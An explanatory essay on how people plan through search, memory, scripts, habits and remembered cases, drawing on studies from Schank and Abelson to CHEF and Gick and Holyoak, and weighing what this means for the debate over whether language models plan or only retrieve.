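# How people plan from memory, habit and shortcuts, and what this implies for language models

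## The argument about retrieval and planning, and the terms it uses

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering where they would lead, as people do when they arrange a trip, cook for guests or look for a move in chess. Psychologists have studied how people plan since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have been writing programs that plan for about as long. In recent years, both fields have debated whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plan. The models write out plans on request, but some researchers hold that this isn't planning, because the models draw the plans from memory instead of working them out. A natural reply is that people do much the same. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how people actually plan and on what we mean by a few terms that are easy to use loosely.

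### Four errands, worked out and remembered

Suppose someone has four errands on a Saturday morning: withdraw cash at the bank, pay for a coat at a dry cleaner that takes only cash, collect a parcel from the post office, and buy frozen food at the supermarket. Four errands can be done in 24 different orders. One way to plan the morning is to list all 24, imagine carrying out each one step by step, discard those that fail, and choose the shortest walk among the rest. Orders that put the cleaner before the bank fail because the shopper has no cash, and orders that don't end at the supermarket fail because the food thaws. That leaves three to compare by distance. This method is *search*, which means generating and comparing possible action sequences, step by step, to find one that reaches the goal. Here the search is exhaustive because it includes every possible sequence.

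Now suppose the same person ran the same errands last month, remembers going to the bank, the post office, the cleaner and the supermarket, and simply sets off. This is *retrieval*, which means producing an action or plan from memory of earlier ones, with or without changes. The walk may be identical to one produced by planning, and a neighbour watching could tell the two apart only if something had changed, for example if the bank had closed down.

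A few more terms describe how big such a problem is. Its *state space* consists of all the possible situations and the moves that link them. In the errands example, a situation consists of the shopper's location and the errands already done. There are 33 situations, including the start at home. The *branching factor* is the average number of moves available in a situation, and the *look-ahead depth* is how many moves ahead a planner considers. The possible sequences of moves form a tree that splits at every choice.

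Exhaustive search is impractical for long plans because the tree of possible sequences grows so fast. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, gives the general rule that K options at each of N steps make K to the power N sequences. Ten options over eight steps make 100 million. A person who could think through one sequence per second, without sleep, would need a little over three years, and adding a ninth step would take nearly 32. Faster computers only postpone the problem, because each further step multiplies the work by ten. Even 4-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares, has around 12 quadrillion positions in which the game isn't over.

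Reducing K or N shortens the search. Looking four steps ahead instead of eight leaves 10,000 sequences, which take less than three hours to check at the same rate. Looking eight steps ahead but dropping half the options at each step leaves 390,625, which take about four and a half days. *Pruning* means dropping a branch without examining what follows it. A *heuristic* is a quick rule or estimate used in place of full calculation, such as "go to the nearest shop next". A planner who uses either may miss the best plan.

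AI researchers define planning problems more strictly. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) describe a classical planning problem as an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. For example, paying the cleaner has the precondition of having cash, and its effects are having a clean coat and less cash. A plan is correct if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. Such problems are, in general, "PSPACE-complete", which means roughly that they are among the hardest a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. The list of actions with their preconditions and effects is a *model of the actions*, and the sceptics' case depends on whether a language model reasons from anything like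 this.

### The sceptical argument

The case comes above all from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group began testing language models on planning problems in 2022. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, doesn't lay it out as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. Planning requires search, or some other reasoning from a model of the actions.
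2. Language models produce plans by approximate retrieval.
3. So language models do not plan.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that approximate retrieval neither is nor includes the required kind of reasoning. Kambhampati comes close to stating this when he writes that finding shortcuts to a correct procedure's answers is not reasoning unless one can also establish from first principles that the hunch is right. Under that exception, a planner that retrieves a plan and then properly checks it would count as reasoning.

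The first premise assumes that planning involves two jobs. The first is knowing the available actions, the standard recipes and the plans that worked before. The second is assembling this knowledge into a plan that can be carried out, even though *subgoals*, the intermediate situations on the way to a goal, can interfere with each other. For example, having frozen food and having a parcel are both subgoals, but if a shopper gets the food first, it spoils while they queue at the post office. Kambhampati accepts that language models have plenty of the knowledge, including past cases, but denies that they can assemble it into a working plan. On this view, a model's wedding plan looks fine because it is abstract and nobody intends to follow it line by line. There is some evidence for dividing planning this way. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam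 and colleagues, 2024) reports that more of the plans language models produce count as workable if graders ignore the ways in which actions block or undo one another.

The second premise rests on how the models produce text. A database returns a stored record exactly, but a language model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval". The result is usually a blend of things in the training text, which explains both the models' fresh-sounding ideas and their invented facts. It also means that a model can't reliably recite even text it was trained on.

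Kambhampati's group offers two arguments that language models only retrieve. The first is that hard problems take longer to work out than easy ones, yet a language model spends the same time on each token whatever the question, even a question that no procedure can always settle. This is a good argument against a model that answers at once, but it is weaker against one that writes several pages first, because more tokens mean more computation. The group replies in a footnote that prompting or training a model to work step by step changes the original prompt or training. That is true, but it doesn't show that the longer computation is retrieval.

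The other argument rests on an experiment with Blocksworld, a standard test in which the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The group gave the actions and relations misleading names, so that picking up a block became "attack", but kept the structure of the problems the same. Ordinary planning software does as well as before. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, went from 210 correct plans out of 600 to one. Retrieval explains this drop naturally, but so might a weak ability to reason that fails in unfamiliar vocabulary, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right. Kambhampati concedes that reasoning is hard to tell from retrieval in people as well as machines, and gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. It may have revealed some reasoning the first time an interviewer asked it, but now it mostly reveals who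 has practised interview questions.

### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a *reasoning model*, meaning a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. The text of that reasoning is the *reasoning trace*. Within about a week, Kambhampati's group had adopted a new term. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) wrote that earlier models were roughly "approximate retrievers", whereas o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". The new model had solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, on which no earlier model had reached 5%.

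Their later account, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025), is more guarded. It could draw on the Chinese company DeepSeek's description of how it trained its model R1. In that training, the model writes many attempts at a question whose answer a program can check. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and repeats the process. This works only if the model already produces a right answer sometimes, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. The training changes only the probabilities of the tokens. R1 still produces them one after another, as its predecessors did, with no separate search procedure. Kambhampati and colleagues call this "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". They wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

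Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). A trace that looks like search is therefore weak evidence that the model found its answer by searching.

So the second premise is now an open question for reasoning models, even among the people who proposed it. The most they would say with confidence is that training has put a good deal of checked reasoning into whatever these models retrieve. That criticism is milder than the original, and such training sounds rather like what practice does to people. Kambhampati had already made this comparison about models that developers train further on solved planning problems. He likened the process to turning System 2 into System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's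 terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking.

### The reply that people retrieve too

The reply leaves the second premise alone and goes for the first. The shopper who follows last month's route has searched nothing, and most people would still say that the shopper had a plan for the morning. If retrieval doesn't disqualify the shopper, why should it disqualify a language model? For this to work, all of the following must be true:

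1. People mostly retrieve their plans.
2. People count as planners while they are retrieving.
3. Retrieval in people and retrieval in language models are alike in the respects that matter for planning.

Measuring how much people retrieve takes experiments. Errands are a poor guide because people might retrieve on easy mornings and search on hard ones. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two ways of choosing. "Model-based" choice simulates the consequences of actions several steps ahead. It is slow, but it works in situations a person has never met. "Model-free" choice relies on how the same or similar actions turned out before. It uses *stored values*, which are remembered estimates of how good a situation or action is, and it is fast but useless without experience. In the most influential laboratory task, people appeared to use a mixture of the two, but this doesn't establish that they mostly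 retrieve, and researchers still argue about how to interpret the results.

Whether someone who relies on retrieval is planning depends partly on the definition. Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the best, so by their definition the shopper on autopilot isn't planning. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) gives a looser definition, reasoning about what to do, which it describes as typical of cognitive science. Setting off along a familiar route doesn't seem to meet even that definition.

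One could also call the shopper a planner because, with the bank closed, the shopper could stop and work out a new order. This appeals to *competence*, what a system can do in principle, rather than *performance*, what it does under given test conditions. Kambhampati's 2024 talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* describes people as having a System 2 that they often don't want to use but will use if given enough incentive. But if competence is what makes people planners, the reply works only if language models have a similar competence, and pointing out that people are often on autopilot doesn't show that they have it.

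There are hints both for and against a likeness between how people and language models plan. Kambhampati sees a parallel with *case-based planning*, in which a planner finds a similar past plan and adapts it. In his account, though, a language model stitches its "case" together on demand, and a separate planning program corrects it. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) offers some support for the likeness. It reports that on problems with several steps, language models rely at first on shallow cues, such as words that a statement shares with the question, and take more account of the goal as they get nearer to it. People also tend to try shallow solutions first. But the resemblance is in the order of events, and a person who reuses a route that worked last month is taking a rather different sort of shortcut from a model that relies on a matching word.

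### Mixing retrieval with search

A planner can use both retrieval and search, so a sign of retrieval, in a person or a program, doesn't show that search was absent. If the shopper has a fifth errand, returning a library book, searching from scratch means considering 120 orders. A shopper who recalls last month's route and keeps the supermarket last still has to search, but only among four places to fit the library in.

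Psychologists have proposed that people save effort in a similar way when they think ahead in general. In the "plan-until-habit" scheme that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, a person simulates a few steps and then uses a stored value in place of simulating the rest. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, searched a tree of moves using neural networks that proposed moves and evaluated positions. Those networks had first learned from the games of human experts. LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues recommend for language models, is also a mixture. The language model proposes a plan, and a separate program checks it against the model of the actions and sends back any errors. This repeats until a plan passes, and the checker guarantees that the finished plan is correct.

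## Scripts and routines as stored plans in everyday action

The reply to the sceptics holds only if people retrieve most of their plans from memory, which seems most likely in everyday routines. Few people work out from scratch each morning how to get dressed. In 1977 Roger Schank, an AI researcher, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, proposed that people remember hundreds of standard sequences of events and actions for familiar situations, such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist. They called these sequences *scripts*.

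### The restaurant script

Their best-known example is eating in a restaurant. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) lists the script's parts. The roles are customer, waiter, cook, cashier and owner, and the props are tables, a menu, food, a bill, money and a tip. The entry conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money. The four scenes are entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each scene consists of smaller actions in a standard order, and most actions make the next one possible. For example, picking up the menu lets the customer choose from it. At the end, the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more money.

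A script works like one large action in a classical planning problem, with the entry conditions as its preconditions and the results as its effects. A hungry person recalls a script that normally ends with not being hungry, and then only has to bring about the entry conditions, perhaps by stopping at a cash machine. Memory supplies the order of the steps, which saves a lot of search. The 24 actions in the restaurant script could be arranged in about 620 sextillion orders, nearly all of them absurd, but someone who knows the script considers only the usual one.

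### What people agree on and what they misremember

Bower and colleagues wanted to know whether people share such scripts. They first asked students for an ordinary, boring story about a lecture, but the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. So they asked 161 Stanford students to list about 20 things that people generally do in one of five situations. The restaurant lists contained 730 actions, of which only four were mentioned by just one person. Even for a visit to the doctor, where the lists varied most, only 36 of the 528 actions were mentioned by just one person.

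People also agree on how a routine divides into parts. Thirty students read ten stories about routine activities and marked where each part ended, with no hint of how many parts to find. The marks from one half of the group correlated with those from the other half at 0.94 or higher for every story (1 would be perfect agreement). People seem to remember "ordering" as a unit that includes the menu and the waiter.

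In a memory experiment, 18 students at another Californian university read 18 short stories and tried to recall them 20 minutes later. When students had read only one story of a given type, 19% of the actions they recalled were parts of the script that the story had never mentioned. The share rose to 31% when they had read two related stories, such as one about a doctor and one about a dentist, but a third story did not raise it further.

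In a recognition test, 45 students rated sentences from 1 (very sure they hadn't read it) to 7 (very sure they had). Sentences from the stories averaged about 5.5, and false sentences that didn't fit the script averaged about 1.7. Script actions that the stories left out averaged 3.9, and reached 4.8 when the student had read three related stories.

To explain this, Bower and colleagues suggest that reading a story leaves both a record of its sentences and a heightened activation of the matching actions in the general script. As the record fades, people rely on the activation and can't tell where it came from. This resembles what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval in language models, at least in that people reproduce a plausible version of the story rather than an exact copy. The remembered order of actions also drifts towards the standard version. When 12 students tried to reconstruct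 routines in which four of the 12 actions were out of place, they moved those actions about 48% of the way back to their usual positions.

These were experiments on reading, and almost all the subjects were students. They show that people have scripts in memory, but not that scripts control what people do when they eat out. Behaviour alone doesn't show that either because, as Bower and colleagues point out, a guest at a state dinner can follow the protocol perfectly by copying the other guests.

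### How routines compete for control

In *Attention to Action* (1980), Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a theory of how remembered routines control action. Its basic unit is the *schema*, a memory structure that controls a particular action or sequence of actions. Schemas contain other schemas. Driving a car, for example, activates schemas for steering, braking and overtaking, and braking has component schemas of its own.

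Each active schema has an activation value, which rises when the surroundings match the schema's triggering conditions, when a larger schema calls on it, or when it serves a current motive. The value falls when another active schema needs the same hand or attention. Once the value passes a threshold, the schema takes control and normally keeps it until it has finished. Norman and Shallice call this process "contention scheduling". It needs no deliberate attention, so a person can brush away an insect or make tea while thinking about something else.

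A separate *supervisory attentional system* can intervene, but only by raising or lowering activation values. It can't select an action directly. Norman and Shallice list five kinds of situation that call for it:

- planning or making a decision;
- troubleshooting when an action goes wrong;
- carrying out a new or poorly learned sequence;
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult;
- overcoming a strong habit or a temptation.

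Supervision is slow and handles one thing at a time. Applying it to a well-practised skill makes the performance less smooth. On this theory, people plan only when no existing schema will achieve the goal, so making tea in the usual way isn't planning. This poses a problem for the reply to the sceptics.

Some of the best evidence for a separate supervisory system comes from people with frontal lobe damage. In a card-sorting test, they tend to keep sorting by a rule that has stopped working, even after the experimenter tells them they are wrong. They are also unusually distractible. The theory attributes these seemingly opposite problems to the loss of supervision. Without it, a schema that is much stronger than the rest stays in control, but when several are about equally strong, control passes easily from one to another.

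### Slips of action

Healthy people make related mistakes. The psychologist James Reason asked 35 people to keep diaries of actions that didn't go as planned. *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (Cooper and Shallice, 2000) reports that they each recorded an average of just under one slip a day. One person went to the garage to drive to work and stopped to put on gardening boots and a jacket. This is a "capture error", in which a familiar routine takes over from the intended one. Other people put shaving cream on a toothbrush, or poured water into a teapot without adding tea.

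Such slips are good evidence that people retrieve everyday actions in chunks. Someone who chose each movement by working out where it led would be unlikely to put on gardening boots to drive to the office. Reason also found that people's median rating of how distracted they had been was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, which fits the theory of a distracted supervisor. But a diary contains only the slips its keeper noticed and wrote down. It also leaves out the actions that went right, so it can't show how often routines fail.

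### Two models of making coffee

Norman and Shallice described their theory only in words. Twenty years later, Cooper and Shallice turned it into a computer program and had it make instant coffee from a simulated hospital breakfast tray with 13 objects. The program's knowledge forms a tree, with making coffee at the top and goals such as having sugar in the mug below it. Each goal has one or more schemas that can achieve it, such as adding sugar from a packet or from a bowl. Single actions like picking up, tearing and pouring are at the bottom.

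The program selects a schema when its activation, which ranges from 0 to 1, passes 0.6. The selected schema then passes activation down to the schemas for its subgoals, and the program ticks off each subgoal once it is done. A typical run took 12 actions. The program picked up a packet of coffee, tore it open, emptied it and put it down, used a spoon to add sugar from the bowl, and then opened the milk carton and poured in some milk. Random noise sometimes made it add the milk before the sugar, or take the sugar from a packet.

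Changing the program's settings produced different slips. When higher schemas and the surroundings supplied too little activation, it opened the milk carton and put it down without pouring. When schemas reinforced themselves too strongly, it drank from the sugar bowl before making the coffee. With more noise and weaker links from schemas to objects, it used the cereal bowl in place of a coffee ingredient. Cooper and Shallice compared such errors with those of patients with "action disorganisation syndrome", in which brain damage disrupts everyday tasks. One patient put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times over 28 filmed breakfasts, although he could still recognise objects.

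Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, built a model with no schemas. It is a recurrent neural network, made up of simple units in layers. One layer receives information about the surroundings, another produces an action, and a hidden layer between them also receives its own previous state, which carries a trace of what has happened so far. Training adjusts the connections until the network produces the right next action at each step of the example sequences. The examples don't mark where a subtask such as adding sugar begins or ends. Although no part of the trained network corresponds to a coffee-making plan, it still makes coffee in an orderly way, one subtask after another.

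Like this network, language models learn by predicting what comes next in a sequence. The network shows that such training can produce behaviour organised into subtasks even if nobody builds a hierarchy of plans into the system. We therefore can't infer from the training method alone that a language model's plans lack this organisation. But the network doesn't compare different ways of making coffee before it starts, so it is no evidence that prediction leads to search.

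### What the two sides say about each other

Botvinick and Plaut object that Cooper and Shallice built much of what needs explaining into their program by hand, including the tree. It isn't obvious how a person could learn such a tree. To store "adding sugar" as a unit, a learner has to know where it starts and stops, but recognising those boundaries seems to require already knowing the sequence. The program also marks subgoals as done without a mechanism that explains how it keeps track of them.

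Another objection is that schemas don't handle context well. Suppose a waiter has three regular customers, one who takes no sugar, one who takes one scoop and one who takes two. A single sugar-adding schema can't produce the right amount for each customer, while three separate schemas wouldn't capture how much the routines have in common. A network can store overlapping versions of the routine in the same connections, and the context determines which one it produces.

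The two models also explain errors differently. Cooper and Shallice need several kinds of fault to produce several kinds of slip, whereas Botvinick and Plaut get a range of slips by degrading the network's internal record of context. Botvinick and Plaut also point to two findings that the hierarchical program doesn't reproduce. People sometimes repeat a whole subtask after doing something else, for example by adding sugar, then milk, then sugar again. And among patients, omissions make up a larger share of the errors of those who make more errors overall. Cooper and Shallice had already acknowledged that their program didn't produce such repeats, and suggested that it might if its record of finished subgoals were unreliable.

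The network's most interesting prediction is that interruptions cause more errors in the middle of a subtask than between subtasks, even though people have to decide what to do next between subtasks. While the network is adding sugar, it doesn't need the information about whether it has added milk, so it represents that information only faintly, and a disturbance can erase it. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005), in *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, tested this prediction by repeatedly interrupting people as they made coffee. Slips were more likely after an interruption in the middle of a subtask than after one at its end. A hierarchical model could perhaps be adjusted to produce the same result, but the network predicted it before the experiment.

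Cooper and Shallice replied in 2006 that people are too flexible for such a network to explain, and that explaining this flexibility requires explicit schemas and goals that cause behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut answered that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken details of one particular program for flaws in its principles. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* gives the hierarchical view some support. It reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine when circumstances changed, and their choice of action depended on more than which steps had gone together in the past.

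That counts against a network limited to the sequences it was trained on, but it doesn't show that routines themselves need a hierarchy. A learned network could handle the usual cases while a supervisory system handles the unusual ones. This combination would fit both the interruption experiment and the experiments on flexibility.

### How much of everyday life is habit

A *habit* is an action that a familiar setting triggers without the person weighing its outcome again. In two diary studies reported in *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) asked people to record every hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. The researchers counted an action as a habit if the person did it almost daily in a stable context. People tended to think about what they were doing except during habits, when they tended to think about something else.

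In *Habits a repeat performance*, Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006) estimate that people repeat about 45% of their everyday behaviour in the same place almost every day, based on diary studies of students and other members of the community. This figure measures only repetition. Somebody who has lunch in the same canteen every day may still consider the alternatives each time, though the wandering thoughts recorded in the diaries suggest that people often don't.

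A newer study distinguishes between starting an action by habit and carrying it out by habit. A person can do either or both. Someone who goes to the gym every Tuesday without thinking about it, but has to concentrate on the exercises, only starts by habit. If they decide to visit a friend and then drive there on autopilot, only the driving is habitual. The distinction fits Norman and Shallice's view that attention matters more for starting actions than for carrying them out.

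In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people six times a day for seven days what they were doing. The participants had started 65% of the behaviours by habit, were carrying out 88% by habit, and had intended 76%. Since 65% and 76% add up to 141%, at least 41% must have been both intended and started by habit.

Most of what people did was automatic in some respect, but most of it was also what they meant to do, so the headline of the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), is misleading. Exercise was an exception to the general pattern, because people often started it out of habit but were less likely to carry it out habitually.

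The 65% figure is based on people's reports of what set off an action, and the earlier 45% on how often they repeated it in the same place, so the difference doesn't show that people have become more habitual. Both figures give some support to the claim that people mostly retrieve plans from memory, at least for ordinary actions. But they count every behaviour equally, whether it is brushing one's teeth or deciding whether to move house. About a third of the behaviours in the 2025 study also weren't started by habit, and the percentages don't show how much thought went into those.

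### What a script leaves open

Even a person who knows the restaurant script perfectly has to fill in details, such as which food to order. Memory supplies typical values for some of the gaps, for example that the waiter is probably between 25 and 45, but these have to change with the context. A child who plays restaurants with dolls expects someone to order and someone to pay, but doesn't expect the food to be hot. Bower and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because script theory doesn't explain how a context cancels some expectations but not others.

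A person also has to choose a script. Fast-food restaurants, French restaurants and picnics each have their own version of the eating script, and all of them satisfy hunger, so the goal alone doesn't determine which one to use. Comparing them by cost, distance and company is a small search, even if each script comes ready-made from memory. A person may also choose the wrong script and have to switch, as when what looked like an ordinary meal out turns out to be a political fund-raising dinner.

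Schank and Abelson described three kinds of interruption to a script. Obstacles prevent a step, as when the menu is in a language the customer can't read. Errors produce the wrong result, as when the waiter brings the wrong dish. Distractions, such as spilled soup, give the customer a new goal. Many interruptions have standard remedies, such as asking for a translation or ordering again. People seem to pay particular attention to interruptions. When 24 students recalled stories about routines, they remembered 53% of the interruptions, compared with 38% of the ordinary script actions and 32% of the irrelevant details.

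Some problems have no standard remedy, though, and nobody can have a script for every situation. Schank and Abelson conclude in *Plans* that people must also have more general planning mechanisms. Bower and colleagues mention a more radical possibility, that people seldom retrieve a complete script. Instead, people may build a model of each situation from what they know and revise it as they go. On either view, a customer who finds the kitchen closed and still wants dinner has to adapt something that worked before or work out what to do from scratch.

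## Planning from remembered cases

The customer who finds the kitchen closed might remember another evening when the same thing happened and they bought bread and cheese nearby and ate in the park. If it's raining tonight, they could buy the same food and eat it at home. This is an example of case-based planning. Unlike a script, which contains what usually happens in restaurants, a case records one occasion, including anything that went wrong.

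Hammond (1986), in *Case-based Planning*, argues that planning is largely remembering. His examples are a surgeon who recalls similar operations, an architect who reworks earlier designs, and a driver who goes home by the usual route. These examples differ more than Hammond suggests, because the driver doesn't need to change anything, while the surgeon has to judge which differences between two patients matter and can't do that just by remembering the first operation. To show how a planner could both recall old plans and adapt them, Hammond wrote CHEF, a program that creates Szechwan recipes from recipes it already has.

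### Beef with broccoli

Suppose a user asks CHEF for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli. CHEF first compares the request with its past failures, which it files under the features that predict them. It has no failures on file for such dishes yet, so it predicts no problems.

It then retrieves a recipe that satisfies as many of the user's requests as possible. Beef with green beans satisfies two of the three, and so does broccoli with tofu. According to CogSci Summaries, an online collection of notes on research papers, CHEF ranks goals by difficulty and breaks such ties by choosing the recipe that already satisfies the harder ones, since that leaves less work. Meat is harder to add to a stir-fry than a vegetable, so CHEF chooses beef with green beans.

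Next, CHEF replaces the beans with broccoli, and a stored rule about broccoli adds a step for chopping it. CHEF then runs the new recipe in a simulator, which stands in for a real kitchen, instead of predicting the result in advance. The beef gives off liquid as it fries, and the broccoli cooks in the liquid and goes soggy. An inexperienced cook would discover this problem in a similar way, by making the dish.

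Now CHEF has to reason from a causal model. It traces the soggy broccoli to liquid from the beef, and concludes that a side effect of frying everything together (a wet pan) spoils a condition that step needs (a dry pan). This diagnosis would fit many dishes, and CHEF uses it to look up general repair strategies. *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail*, by Hammond, argues that causal explanations like this let a planner decide between possible repairs. One strategy is to get rid of the liquid during cooking, but CHEF has no way to do that. Another is to split the step, so CHEF fries the broccoli alone, takes it out, fries the beef, and puts the broccoli back at the end. It retrieves the strategies from memory, but needs the causal model to choose one and fit it to the recipe.

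Finally, CHEF stores the new recipe under its ingredients, its style and the problem it avoids. It also records that stir-frying meat with a crisp vegetable is likely to make the vegetable soggy. If someone later asks for chicken with snow peas, CHEF predicts this problem and retrieves the beef and broccoli recipe, which contains neither chicken nor peas but already solves it. In *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures*, Hammond calls this approach "anticipate and avoid" and contrasts it with the "create and debug" approach of other planners at the time.

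CHEF does very little search, because it hardly compares alternative sequences of steps. But it falls under the exception in Kambhampati's argument, since it can work out why a retrieved plan failed and how to fix it. The second time, it avoids soggy vegetables by retrieval alone, so someone who saw it make only the chicken dish could easily conclude that it can't reason about liquid in a pan. Someone could just as easily credit that reasoning to a program that had only been given the finished recipe and the warning by its programmer, since it would make the same dish.

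Hammond wrote CHEF's causal rules by hand for a very small world, so the program shows that the method can work but is not evidence that cooks use it.

### When adapting a plan is harder than starting again

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, reusing a plan saves no effort over generating a new one.

There is probably no method that can always adapt a plan quickly, even when the new problem adds only one goal to the old one. Such a method could also plan a whole day from scratch quickly. It would start with no goals and an empty plan, adapt the plan to include a trip to the bank, adapt it again to include the dry cleaner, and so on. A list of 20 goals would take 20 quick adaptations. But nobody knows a way of planning from scratch that is quick in every case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

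Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make planning harder. Nebel and Koehler describe a class of problems that a computer can always plan quickly from scratch, but for which finding the new plan that keeps the most old steps is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. The planner has to decide which old steps to drop, and each extra step doubles the number of possible selections. Keeping old steps can still make sense for someone who has already committed to them, such as a traveller who has paid for the hotels.

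A planner also has to find a suitable old plan and decide which of its objects correspond to which new ones. If the old and new problems have eight blocks each, there are 40,320 ways to pair the blocks, and the planner may have to consider many old plans. Nebel and Koehler proved that this matching is also hard in general.

They then tested two programs that reuse plans. The first, SPA, had to stack eight blocks. When the old problem differed only in the number of blocks, reusing its plan never took longer than planning from scratch. When the starting arrangements also differed, the savings became unpredictable, and adapting the old plan sometimes took more than five times as long as making a new one. The second program, MRL, saved time by reusing plans for handling email but lost time when it reused plans for stacking blocks. Any block in the old problem could be matched with any block in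 the new one, so MRL had many pairings to consider. Email problems had fewer possible pairings because a message can't be matched with a mailbox.

These were narrow tests, but they suggest why reuse can help in practice despite the proof. The proof covers the worst case but doesn't show how often it comes up. Errands are more like email than like blocks, since it's obvious which parts of an old plan correspond to which parts of a new one. Nebel and Koehler also mention factories that plan how to make a new product by editing the plan for a similar one, which works because similar designs need similar plans. So reuse should help people when similar problems have similar solutions and the right case comes to mind easily, which it often doesn't.

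### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a problem about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up a large force but let small groups pass. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress together. In some conditions the experimenters hinted that a story might help with the tumour problem, but didn't explain how.

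| What the students had | Number of students | Gave the converging-rays solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, and a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, one of them relevant, and no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The same three stories, and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| One memorised story, and no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students, after a hint | 17 | 76% |

The students who missed the connection remembered the story. In the experiment with three stories, those who received no hint had recalled about 34 of its 43 statements, slightly more than those who received a hint. Even the 20% success rate may overstate how many students made the connection, because two of the three successful students gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories.

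Some of these groups were small, but the pattern has held up. In Pedone et al.'s (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, about 10% of people found the solution without a story, about 30% found it after reading one, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* replicated the benefit of the hint.

People can find the right case and still fail to use it. In another version of the story, the general sends small groups down every road to put on an impressive parade. This is the same solution to a different problem, and only 49% of students who read this version solved the tumour problem, even with a hint. Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish matching the parts of two problems from adapting the old procedure to the new problem. In their experiments with mathematical problems, students who matched the parts correctly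 could still fail to adapt the procedure.

A remembered case can also mislead. Of the students who read a story in which the general dug a tunnel under the mines, eight out of ten suggested operating to clear a path for the rays or inserting a tube, although the problem rules out operating. Among students who had read a different story or none, 43% did. A helpful case also seems to keep people from thinking of other solutions. Of the students without a story, 28% proposed protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read about the attack on the fortress.

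CHEF would do better here in one respect, because it files recipes by the problems they avoid and can find one even when all the ingredients are different. People seem to depend much more on surface resemblance. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices in statistics and computer programming often use earlier example problems as guides, but people transfer solutions much less often between subjects that look different on the surface. Gick and Holyoak deliberately chose a remote case. Everyday cases usually look like the problem at hand, so the 20% and 41% probably underestimate how often people find useful ones. Even so, people often neglect their own similar past projects when they forecast how long a new one will take.

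It may also matter whether people see the problem or the cue first. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people problems first and relevant cues later, and people used the cues without being told they were relevant. Gick and Holyoak had tried this order with the tumour problem and found no advantage. About 35% of students noticed and used the story on their own, whether they read it before or after first attempting the problem. Christensen and Schunn used different problems and compared each person with their own usual performance, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

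### Reminders of a single choice

Reminding someone of one past episode can also affect much smaller decisions. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017) asked 21 people to choose 130 times between two virtual slot machines. Each choice won or lost $5, and the chances of winning changed over time. After every choice, the machine issued a "ticket" with a photograph of a different everyday object.

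The experimenters showed the player a photograph 32 times during the game and asked whether they recognised it. Each photograph was a reminder of an earlier choice, made 39 turns before on average. The player became more likely to pick the same machine next if that choice had won, and the other machine if it had lost. The effect was about as large as that of a reward received two or three turns earlier.

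This is hard to explain if people rely only on a stored value, such as a running average of each machine's rewards. The photograph contained no new information about the machines, so it shouldn't have changed the average. Bornstein and colleagues conclude that people estimate a machine's value when they choose, by recalling individual past results.

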